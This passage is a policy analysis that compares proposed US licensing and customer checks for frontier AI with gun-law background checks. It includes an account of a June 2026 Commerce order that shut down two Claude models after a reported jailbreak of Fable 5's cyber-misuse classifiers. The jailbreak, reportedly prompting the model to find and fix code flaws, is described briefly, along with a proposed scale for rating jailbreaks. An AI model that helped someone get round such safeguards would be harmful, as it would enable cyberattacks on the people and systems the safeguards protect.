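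The emergency power comes closest to gun law's barred categories of buyers, because an order may apply to "particular persons or categories of persons". The Secretary could tell a developer to cut off anonymous accounts, for example, or perhaps let it keep serving only customers whose identity it had verified. But gun law's categories are permanent and written into the statute, while those in an emergency order would last for months and depend on the Secretary. A developer that had never asked who its customers were would also struggle to comply in time.

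The Under Secretary might be able to create a lasting customer check by regulation. Under the bill, this official sets minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which must explain how developers reduce catastrophic risks. Those requirements could arguably include verifying the people who use a developer's most dangerous capabilities. But developers could object that Congress had listed the framework's contents without mentioning customers, and the summary describes the rulemaking power as narrow, so a legislature that wants a customer check should write one into the law.

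The July bill would stop states from placing new duties on developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risk. The auditing category includes requirements to get approval before releasing a model, so the bill would probably rule out a state licence for developers. The summary names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. States could still regulate companies that deploy other firms' models, so a state law making resellers check their customers would probably survive.

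### Holding back GPT-5.6

While Congress considered the bill, the executive branch was already influencing when companies released their models. The executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary reviews and disclaimed any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two models made by the AI company Anthropic, which led Anthropic to take them offline.

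OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it began with what it called a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners, whose names it gave to the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to reach general release as fast as it could. On 8 July, the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

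The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to de facto licensing because they let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. A company that has just seen the government force a rival's models offline is unlikely to treat the next request as optional. The administration did not publish its August framework for these reviews. The Center warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access, or hold back a model that competes with a company in which the president's family has invested. It does not allege that either has happened.

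The government says the reviews are voluntary. The Center considers the June export controls a stark contradiction of the order, but the order's disclaimer states only that the relevant section does not authorise mandatory licensing. Because the Commerce Department acted under export-control powers, the government can defend its actions as consistent with the order. In practice, though, the reviews are not voluntary. OpenAI delayed general release at the government's request and waited for official approval before going ahead. This resembles the licensing of gun makers, except that gun makers also have published conditions to meet, a 60-day deadline for a decision and recourse to a court.

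OpenAI also gave the government its list of partners in the limited preview before any crime had occurred. Such a list resembles the central registry that Congress has forbidden for ordinary guns. Sharing names in this way is easier to defend for a handful of organisations testing a new model than for millions of ordinary users. Legislators writing a customer-check law would need to decide whether the government receives customers' names routinely or only when it investigates a particular case.

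Criticism has also come from the right. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) calls the reviews "a licensing system in disguise" and thinks them worse than an open one. Londoño thinks formal pre-approval also invites political favouritism and regulatory capture, where the regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. But a regulator such as the Food and Drug Administration has to tie decisions to specific risks, give reasons and allow appeals. The White House process has no public standard for a safe model, so a company cannot know in advance what to fix, or easily dispute the result.

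Both organisations want Congress to replace this process with statutory rules. The FRONTIER Act would do part of that. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency orders. A developer could sue over any other restriction on that ground. The government might avoid this limit by citing a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign rivals. It is also unclear whether an informal request like the one to OpenAI would count as a restriction.

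### Should developers need a licence?

The main argument for licensing is that some harms are too severe to deal with afterwards. A court can award damages to the victims of a defective product, but no developer could compensate the victims of a pandemic. A licence lets the government set conditions in advance. Smith suggests secure facilities, programmes to catch insiders who might steal the weights, and regular tests during training. After release, the developer might have to monitor what people ask the model and how it responds. The government could act against a developer that broke these conditions without waiting for an attack.

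Smith also identifies the main difficulties. Complex rules could entrench a few rich companies, while loopholes could leave serious dangers unregulated. When Smith was writing in 2024, the science of testing models was at an early stage, and most of the expertise was in industry and universities. Developers were still discovering new abilities in models they had already released. A regulator that cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one will either approve everything or cause long delays, and an official with that much discretion can also use it to punish political enemies.

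The gun licence avoids much of this because ATF only compares the applicant with a short list of conditions. An AI licence could likewise use conditions that inspectors can verify, such as protecting the weights, keeping logs and checking customers. Officials would have little room for favouritism and would not need to predict everything a model might do. But a company could meet every condition and still release a catastrophically dangerous model. Congress could pair such a licence with emergency orders like those in the FRONTIER Act, so that routine licensing would not depend on the hardest judgements.

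Dean Ball has proposed a voluntary alternative. Private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Gun makers already have similar protection under the 2005 Act, but Ball's scheme would at least require certification in return. It would also spare developers from waiting for an official's permission. But a reckless developer could stay out. Developers that joined would have less reason to worry about what their customers were doing, so the certifying bodies would need to require customer checks.

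### The bills in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act started as part of a broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. That draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The sponsors spent seven weeks revising it and narrowed its effect on state laws, Capitol Releases reports. The resulting bill, H.R. 9925, had three sponsors from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees on 23 July, with no action after that. The House was slow with AI bills generally. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

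Other members of Congress proposed powers to stop dangerous models. A bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

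By early December there was a bill that went further than the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. It would create a full licensing regime, in which developers need approval before they release an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe the bill as in effect formalising what the Trump administration already does. Independent verifiers would still do the testing.

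The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Its sponsors, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, had published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the new bills but point out that most of it would not take effect for 18 months.

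Trahan has also produced a revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte has not formally joined. Unlike the July version, it would leave stronger state laws in place, as would the MONITOR and SAFE bills. Bills that have not become law will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs. A White House body called the SI Force has already given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, which the FRONTIER Act would have required by law, among other things.

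## Barred gun buyers and the background check

The Gun Control Act specifies which customers gun sellers must refuse, which the FRONTIER Act would not do for AI developers. Section 922(g) of the gun law makes it a crime for nine categories of people to possess guns or ammunition, and section 922(d) makes it a crime to sell to them. Under the U.S. Code, anyone who knowingly breaks either rule can go to prison for up to 15 years.

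### Who may not have a gun

Most of the nine categories depend on an earlier decision by a court or another official body. The last column of the table comes from *Background Checks for Firearm Transfers, 2021* (Davis, Karberg and colleagues, 2025), which tallies the reasons federal, state and local agencies gave for refusing buyers.

| Who may not possess a gun | What puts a person in the category | Share of refusals, 2021 |
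|---|---|---|
| People convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison | A conviction | 35% |
| Fugitives from justice | Flight, usually with an arrest warrant | 4% |
| Unlawful users of controlled drugs, and addicts | Drug use or addiction, with no official decision needed | 7% |
| People whom an authority has found mentally unfit, or committed to a mental institution | A ruling or a committal | 7% |
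| Foreigners in the country illegally and, with exceptions, those on temporary visas | Immigration status | 2% |
| People with a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces | A military sentence | Not counted separately |
| People who have renounced US citizenship | A formal renunciation | Not counted separately |
| People under certain restraining orders for domestic violence | A court order | 3% |
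| People convicted of a domestic violence misdemeanour | A conviction | 6% |

States can add their own bans, which accounted for another 19 percent of refusals. Some states also refuse buyers who have a felony arrest with no recorded outcome, though federal law does not bar them.

The ban on sales covers everyone in the table and some others. People under indictment for a serious crime may keep the guns they own but may not buy more, and they made up 6 percent of refusals. Title 18 of the U.S. Code bars licensed dealers from selling any gun to someone under 18, or a handgun to someone under 21. In 2022 Congress extended the ban to buyers who intend to pass the gun to a barred buyer. No database can show what a buyer intends, so a dealer has to notice something suspicious.

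### What the seller must know

A seller violates the U.S. Code's ban on selling guns to certain categories of people only by selling while "knowing or having reasonable cause to believe" that the buyer belongs to one of them. A dealer has reasonable cause if a customer mentions an outstanding arrest warrant, but not if the customer is a stranger who hides a conviction.

This standard protects honest sellers, but on its own it also rewards sellers who don't ask. For 25 years after 1968, dealers mostly had to take a buyer's signed answers on trust, so barred buyers who were willing to lie could usually get a gun without the dealer breaking the law. An AI company would be in the same position under a law that punished it for knowingly serving a barred customer but did not require it to identify its customers.

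The Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act of 1993 required background checks on people buying guns from dealers. From 1994, while the FBI built a national system, state and local agencies checked buyers, mainly of handguns, and refused 312,000 of 12.7 million applications. Dealers had to start contacting the FBI's system on 30 November 1998, according to the Federal Register (1998).

The Congressional Research Service (2025) calls the National Instant Criminal Background Check System a "system of systems". The system searches federal, state, local, tribal and territorial records. A dealer who has received a denial cannot claim not to have known that the buyer was barred. Even after a clear result, a dealer must refuse the sale if they have other grounds to think the buyer is barred.

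### A sale at the counter

A typical sale at a licensed dealer goes like this:

1. The buyer shows a government photo identity document.
2. The buyer fills in Form 4473, which asks about each barred category and whether the buyer is the real purchaser. The buyer signs to certify the answers, and a deliberate lie is a crime.
3. The dealer sends the buyer's name and description to the FBI, or to a state agency that runs its own checks.
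4. The system looks for matching records in three national databases. One is an index of criminal histories, another holds records such as warrants and protection orders, and the last lists people barred for other reasons.
5. The dealer receives an answer of proceed, delay or deny.

According to a Washington State Patrol guide for police (2023), an answer of "proceed" means that the search found nothing disqualifying, "deny" means that it found something disqualifying, and "delay" means that somebody has to look further. If the buyer has told the dealer that they are not a US citizen, the system also queries the immigration authorities. Everytown (2024) reports that more than 90 percent of FBI checks are completed immediately.

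The dealer does not find out why the system refused a buyer, and so never sees the buyer's criminal or psychiatric history. The FBI deletes the buyer's details after a successful check, so that the system does not become a gun registry. Investigators can get an alert when a particular person goes through a check, but ATF's recent reforms allow this only for federal gun-trafficking violations. A check on AI customers could work similarly, with the company sending a name to a government service and receiving only a yes or no.

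In some states, a permit to carry a gun exempts its holder from further background checks for up to five years, because the state checked the holder before issuing it. A holder convicted in the meantime should lose the permit, but the dealer relies on the state to notice the conviction. An AI company's verification of API customers would go out of date in the same way unless the company repeated its checks.

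### When no answer comes

If a check is delayed, federal law lets the dealer hand over the gun after three business days unless the FBI has denied the sale by then, though some states require a longer wait. ATF's *Questions and Answers* explains that the day of the request doesn't count. If a dealer requests a check on a Thursday and state offices close for the weekend, the three days end on Tuesday and the dealer may hand over the gun on Wednesday. The dealer can choose to keep waiting, and a denial that arrives before the handover still stops the sale, even after the three days have passed.

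The FBI keeps working on an unresolved check until it has to delete the request. If it finds a barring record after the dealer has handed over the gun, it tells ATF, which has to try to get the gun back. In 2023, the FBI sent ATF 3,139 cases that might have required retrieving a gun, according to the FBI's *National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS) Denials Report* (2024). During the surge in gun sales of 2020 and 2021, about a million checks, or 4.2 percent, took longer than three business days, according to NBC News' *The FBI didn’t finish over 1 million gun background checks in time*. The FBI eventually finished about a quarter of them and found 11,564 people who had bought guns they were barred from buying.

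The best-known failure of this kind preceded the shooting of 17 June 2015, when a gunman killed nine people at the Emanuel African Methodist Episcopal Church in Charleston, South Carolina. He had bought his pistol from a dealer that April, after three business days had passed with the check unresolved. The examiner had found a drug arrest but needed the police report to see whether it barred him from buying a gun. The records pointed to the wrong police agency, and the examiner never got the report, in which the gunman had admitted possessing drugs. The FBI's director said that summer that the report would have led to a denial. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control*, nobody has definitely established that the arrest record barred the sale.

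Campaigners for stricter laws call the three-day rule the Charleston loophole and want a longer wait. Supporters of gun rights reply that the government should make its checks faster and more accurate, so that eligible buyers do not suffer for its delays. In the Charleston case, both the deadline and the records were at fault. More time would have helped only if the examiner had found the right agency. A conviction for a serious crime would probably have shown up in the criminal-history index within minutes, but the evidence of the buyer's drug use was in a local police file that an examiner had to find and interpret.

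The Bipartisan Safer Communities Act of 2022 allowed more time for background checks on buyers under 21. For these buyers, the FBI also asks state and local officials for records that its databases may not hold, including juvenile records. If something needs further investigation, the dealer must wait up to 10 business days instead of three, according to the Justice Department. By early January 2024 the FBI had run more than 200,000 of these checks and denied more than 1,900 sales. The Justice Department reported that 527 of the denials depended entirely on the extra enquiries, which is roughly one check in 380. Policymakers have to weigh any benefit against the work of contacting officials about every young buyer, though a single missed record can matter a great deal.

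### Totals, mistakes and appeals

The FBI processed 25.05 million checks in 2025, down from 26.8 million in 2024, according to Beautiful Public Data's *U.S. Firearm Background Checks Declined for Fifth Straight Year in 2025*. There were far fewer gun sales than checks, because states also use the system to issue permits and recheck permit holders. In December 2025 the FBI counted 2.22 million checks. The gun industry's adjusted figure, intended to isolate sales, was 1.59 million, according to The Shooting Wire's *NSSF-Adjusted NICS Background Checks for December, Q4 and Annual 2025* (2026).

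Figures for refusals take longer to appear because many come from the states. The latest national count, by Davis and colleagues, covers 2021. Agencies received about 22.4 million applications to buy a gun or get a permit that year and refused about 371,000, or 1.7 percent. The FBI handled about half. It denied 116,587 sales in 2023, and more than 110,000 in 2024 according to Giffords' *NICS Reporting Procedures*. These figures don't show how many refused buyers later got a gun another way, such as through a private sale.

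The results of a background check depend on records that the FBI does not control. The FBI has records of federal convictions, but Giffords points out that state convictions and mental health rulings reach the system only if states choose to send them. Some states send far more than others. A missing record usually produces a false "proceed", which may never be discovered.

Wrong denials are easier to count because buyers can appeal to the FBI or to the state that ran the check. The FBI received 22,615 challenges in 2023. By the end of the year it had upheld 12,406 denials and overturned 6,263, or about a third of those it had decided. The rest were still undecided. The most common reason for a successful appeal, in 27 percent of cases, was that fingerprints showed the barring record belonged to someone else. Another 22 percent involved incomplete state records, such as a charge recorded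 without the outcome of the case.

The successful appeals equal about 5 percent of that year's denials. The true rate of mistaken denials could be higher, since some eligible buyers probably give up. The first search uses names and descriptions, so it can confuse people whose names and descriptions are similar. An AI company that screened customers by name would have the same problem, and a worldwide customer base would include many more people who share a name. The company would need an appeals process and stronger proof of identity to settle disputes.

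Refused buyers seldom face prosecution, even though many of them must have lied on the form. ATF referred 9,009 denials to its field offices in 2023, and by the end of the year 14 had led to an indictment and five to a conviction. Since 2022 the FBI has had to tell local police within 24 hours when it denies a sale, but the police don't have to act on it. In practice, the main consequence of trying to buy a gun illegally from a dealer is being refused the sale. Someone refused by one AI company could likewise try another, unless companies shared their refusals.

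### A marijuana user and his pistol

In June 2026 the Supreme Court considered the one category of barred buyer that depends on private behaviour. Ali Hemani, a Texas-born citizen of the United States and Pakistan, lived with his parents near Dallas. In 2022 federal agents searched the family's home because they suspected terrorism-related activity. They found a 9mm pistol, 60 grams of marijuana and 4.7 grams of cocaine, according to *Supreme Court rules in favor of man facing gun ban* (Bomboy, 2026). Hemani handed over the gun and told the agents that he used marijuana about every other day.

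More than six months later, prosecutors charged Hemani with a single crime, possessing a gun as an unlawful drug user. They relied only on his admission about marijuana. They did not claim that he was an addict, that drugs had ever made him dangerous, or that he had done anything with the pistol except keep it at home. The lower courts ruled for Hemani, and all nine Supreme Court justices agreed with that result in *United States v. Hemani* (2026). Justice Gorsuch wrote for seven of them.

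Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required the government to show that a gun restriction fits the country's historical tradition. The restriction should resemble old laws in its purpose and in how it works, though it need not copy one. The government compared drug users with the "habitual drunkards" whom early American laws allowed officials to confine, place under a guardian, or require to post a bond.

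Gorsuch found that the comparison failed on every point. The old laws covered people whose drinking left them unable to manage their lives, not everyone who drank regularly, such as John Adams, who had hard cider with breakfast. Most of the laws aimed to make people work, protect their families from ruin or prevent scandal, and had little to do with armed violence. Under the government's theory, a student who regularly took a friend's Adderall to study for exams would also be barred from having a gun.

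The old laws also usually required an official to hold some kind of proceeding before a drunkard lost any liberty. Under the government's reading of the modern ban, a drug user loses the right to a gun automatically, "all without any pre-deprivation process". A criminal trial comes only after the person has broken the ban. The Court contrasted this with the bans on felons and people committed to mental institutions, both of whom have already been through some official process. It said its opinion cast no doubt on those bans.

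The ruling is narrow. It blocks the prosecution of a man for owning a gun when the only evidence against him is that he uses marijuana a few times a week. It does not decide whether Congress may disarm addicts or people who are currently intoxicated. The government may still try to prove that a particular user is dangerous, or that a certain drug always makes its users dangerous. Congress could also pass a more targeted ban, an option that the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Federal Gun Ban Unconstitutional as Applied to Marijuana User* (2026) raises. The Court did not rule on the sale bar, so dealers must still refuse to sell guns to people they know to be unlawful drug users.

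Even so, the decision creates a problem for the background check. A database might show that someone failed a drug test, but not how much they use or whether their drug use makes them dangerous. If courts start to require that kind of evidence for drug users, a check that takes minutes cannot provide it.

The felony category depends on the longest sentence the law allows for the crime, so it includes people who were never violent. Justice Jackson noted in her concurrence that lower courts disagree about whether such people can be disarmed. One appeals court held that the government could not disarm a man over a conviction for failing to pay child support, while others have upheld the ban for nonviolent felons generally. A dealer's check can easily find a conviction, but judges may still ask whether it is a good enough reason to bar the buyer.

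### Which AI customers could a check identify?

Dealers can apply the list because, for most categories, someone else has already decided whether the buyer belongs in them. A judge convicts or commits a person, a clerk records it, and the dealer only has to check whether the record exists. *Hemani* concerned the right to bear arms and would not directly govern a law on access to AI. But a legislature choosing which AI customers to bar could usefully apply the same test, asking whether an official has already made a decision about the person and whether the company can find out.

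Sanctioned people and organisations pass this test most easily. The Treasury Department publishes a list of those Americans may not do business with, including their known aliases. Banks already screen customers against it, and American AI companies must obey the same sanctions. The Treasury can impose civil penalties on a company that unknowingly deals with a sanctioned customer, so companies have a much stronger reason to check than they would under the gun seller's standard.

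The sanctions list, though, omits some companies that are sanctioned because listed people own at least half of them, so a seller may have to investigate who owns a customer. It also misses front companies that sanctioned groups have set up and officials have not yet identified. The Treasury normally adds names without first holding a hearing, which is easier to accept for a foreign weapons supplier than for an American who would lose access to an everyday tool.

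Gun law already has a dispute over administrative decisions of this kind. The Department of Veterans Affairs used to report veterans to the background check system after deciding that they could not manage their own benefits. Critics objected that being bad with money does not make someone dangerous, and in 2024 Congress restricted such reporting unless a judge had found the veteran dangerous. *Correcting VA's Violations of Veterans' Due Process and Second Amendment Rights*, testimony by the Congressional Research Service, discusses the dispute. Lawmakers who used an existing government list in an AI law would similarly need to ask why officials had put people on it.

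The FBI's criminal-history index should include many people convicted of computer crimes. An AI company could not use the gun background-check system to look them up, because federal rules limit that system mostly to purposes connected with guns and explosives. Congress had to authorise its use even for gun dealers checking their own employees, and the FBI then proposed rules to carry out that change (Federal Register, 2024). Congress could create a similar service for AI.

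It is less clear that such a service would stop many attackers. Skilled criminals abroad often have no American conviction, and some people with old convictions now work in computer security. The ban would also need a careful definition of computer crime, which can mean anything from attacking a hospital to logging in to a former partner's email. A ban limited to serious and recent offences would be easier to defend but would catch even fewer people.

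It is hard to check whether a customer is a foreign national. A passport shows that its holder is a citizen of the issuing country, but it doesn't rule out a second citizenship. Hemani would have counted as an American or a Pakistani depending on which passport he showed. There is also no complete register of US citizens for a company to search, and many Americans have no passport. The gun check avoids part of this problem by asking buyers about their citizenship and querying the immigration authorities about those who say they are not citizens. It still makes mistakes. The FBI overturned 68 denials in 2023 for the recorded reason that the buyer was a US citizen.

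Gun law also does not bar people simply for being foreign. Permanent residents can buy guns, and so can some visitors on temporary visas. A rule that barred every foreign national from using a model would go further, because it would exclude them without any decision about what they had done. To enforce it reliably, an AI company would have to ask all its customers for proof of citizenship, including the Americans it was not meant to affect.

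## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Claude models

The Commerce Department imposed a very similar rule on 12 June 2026. It ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own employees, from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. The controls lasted 18 days.

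The two models are the same system with different safeguards. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defensive work, through Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for the general public. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this version had extra filters called classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block apparent requests for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic released both models on 9 June.

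### From launch to shutdown

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat it did not describe. Anthropic did not comply. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

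Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get an "individually-validated license" before providing either model to any foreign destination or "foreign person", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could formally apply for permission, and Lutnick explained how, but case-by-case approval is little use to a company that has to decide the same evening what to do about millions of users.

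The shutdown alarmed America's allies. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Several European politicians concluded that their countries needed AI that Washington could not switch off.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter gave no facts to support this. The next day, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that a trusted partner had found the jailbreak, that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had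 refused. Officials reportedly also suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Nobody has explained the basis for that suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the flaws the company had seen Fable find this way were minor and already known. Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

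Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

Anthropic's tests cover only what Amazon's researchers obtained, though. Officials could reasonably worry about what a more determined attacker would get, since the full abilities of Mythos lay behind Fable's filters. Anthropic expected that somebody would eventually find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. But a government that acted on that worry alone would have to stop every strong model, because no developer can yet rule out jailbreaks.

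The government has said little about its own evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does such assessments. According to Anthropic, researchers from the centre tested Fable's safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw, but it would help to know whether the centre thought this was one.

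### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first. On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide it to organisations named in an annex, and to the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the annex covered more than 100 American companies and agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He left the controls on Fable in place.

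Mythos came back a few days before Fable, even though it has fewer safeguards. The government knew who would be using Mythos, while anybody could sign up for Fable. During those days, officials apparently trusted a list of known customers more than Anthropic's filters.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to users around the world the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, help to develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic published its own, more detailed list of commitments:

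- Give government evaluators early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- Tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- Set up teams for joint research with the government and provide computing power for it.
- Work towards a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Neither account of the deal includes a promise to check customers' nationality, although the order was based entirely on nationality. Anthropic adopted identity checks for some cyber work only later.

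Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have also started drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, the technique in Amazon's report would score low on the first criterion. If the scale had existed in June, the two sides could at least have argued from the same criteria.

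### Is access an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. The department had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The government did not publish this letter, so the first commentators had to guess at its legal basis.

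Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Neither power fits the order well. The regulation concerns a short list of countries such as China and Russia, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality, including Canadians and Britons.

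The order could cover people inside the United States because of the "deemed exports" rule. If an engineer from India reads controlled source code in a Boston office, the law treats this as an export to India. The rule does not count permanent residents as foreign, so the order was somewhat narrower than a ban on all foreign nationals.

What counts as releasing an AI model is much less clear. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes the model's weights, its outputs and access to the running model. The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect only foreign employees who handle them. Under that reading, the order would have shut out some of the people Anthropic needed to fix the jailbreak.

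A customer with API access never sees the weights or the source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that such remote use of software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked the power to control it.

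The government could reply that access lets people copy the model by distillation, or training another model on its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay anticipates this reply and compares the model to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule exempts the version of a program that a computer runs, even though skilled engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests that some answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they help somebody build equipment for cyberattacks. But Lutnick's letter controlled the models regardless of what users asked them.

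The legal case for the order therefore looks fairly good where it covers employees with access to the weights and weak where it covers anyone else. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued over the order on 23 June, arguing among other things that it exceeded the department's powers. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later.

### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

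Anthropic explained that it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An email address and a payment card do not show a user's nationality, and an IP address at best shows where the user is.

Business customers made the problem harder because a company may build a model into its sales software or programming tools, and the requests then reach Anthropic from one account, no matter who typed them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to find every such connection and work out which of their foreign employees and contractors could use it. Anthropic would have had to rely on thousands of firms to do this correctly on a Friday night.

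Anthropic had a few hours to comply with the order and no government database to consult. Gun dealers got far more help, since the FBI had five years to build the background check system they use.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in an essay that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. The June order is better evidence that they can work without one. A letter to one company made two models unavailable worldwide in under five hours, which no gun regulator could do with a pistol. This was possible because Anthropic had kept the weights on servers it controlled. API access was an excellent chokepoint for cutting off all users, but nobody had built a way to block only some of them.

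### A letter compared with a statute

| | The gun law's ban on sales | The June order |
|---|---|---|
| Form | An act of Congress | A letter to one company |
| Who could read it | Anyone | Anthropic, until the press got copies |
| Who is barred | People in listed categories, mostly after an official decision about them | People who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents, and foreign firms |
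| How the seller can tell | A search of government records | No central record to search |
| Remedy for a mistake | An appeal to the FBI or the state | Negotiation by Anthropic, or a lawsuit |
| Who can end it | Congress, or the courts | The Commerce Secretary, or the courts |

Four House members from both parties sent Lutnick questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether it had tested other developers' models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted. A gun dealer can answer the equivalent questions by reading the statute. Even an ordinary export licence gets more scrutiny than this order did, because the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, whereas Kessler said that "is informed" letters do not need their formal approval.

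The defence of the letter is that it was fast. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless (2026) sets out the case that officials who fear a dangerous leak should stop the export first and settle the technical argument afterwards. That is reasonable in an emergency, but Lutnick could have acted just as quickly under a law with the FRONTIER Act's safeguards, because the whole shutdown would have fitted inside one of that bill's 45-day provisional orders.

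Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department could also publish a control on models above some technical threshold, using a category it keeps for newly restricted items. Other developers would then know in advance whether the rule applied to them.

### Was the order political?

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration when the letter arrived. Earlier in 2026 it had refused contract terms letting the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated on social media, writing that events kept proving the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out.

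The government also reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told the Treasury Secretary that the concern extended to every laboratory's frontier models. Yet only Anthropic received a letter. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the administration, could not tell whether the motive was a legal campaign against the company or extreme caution about national security.

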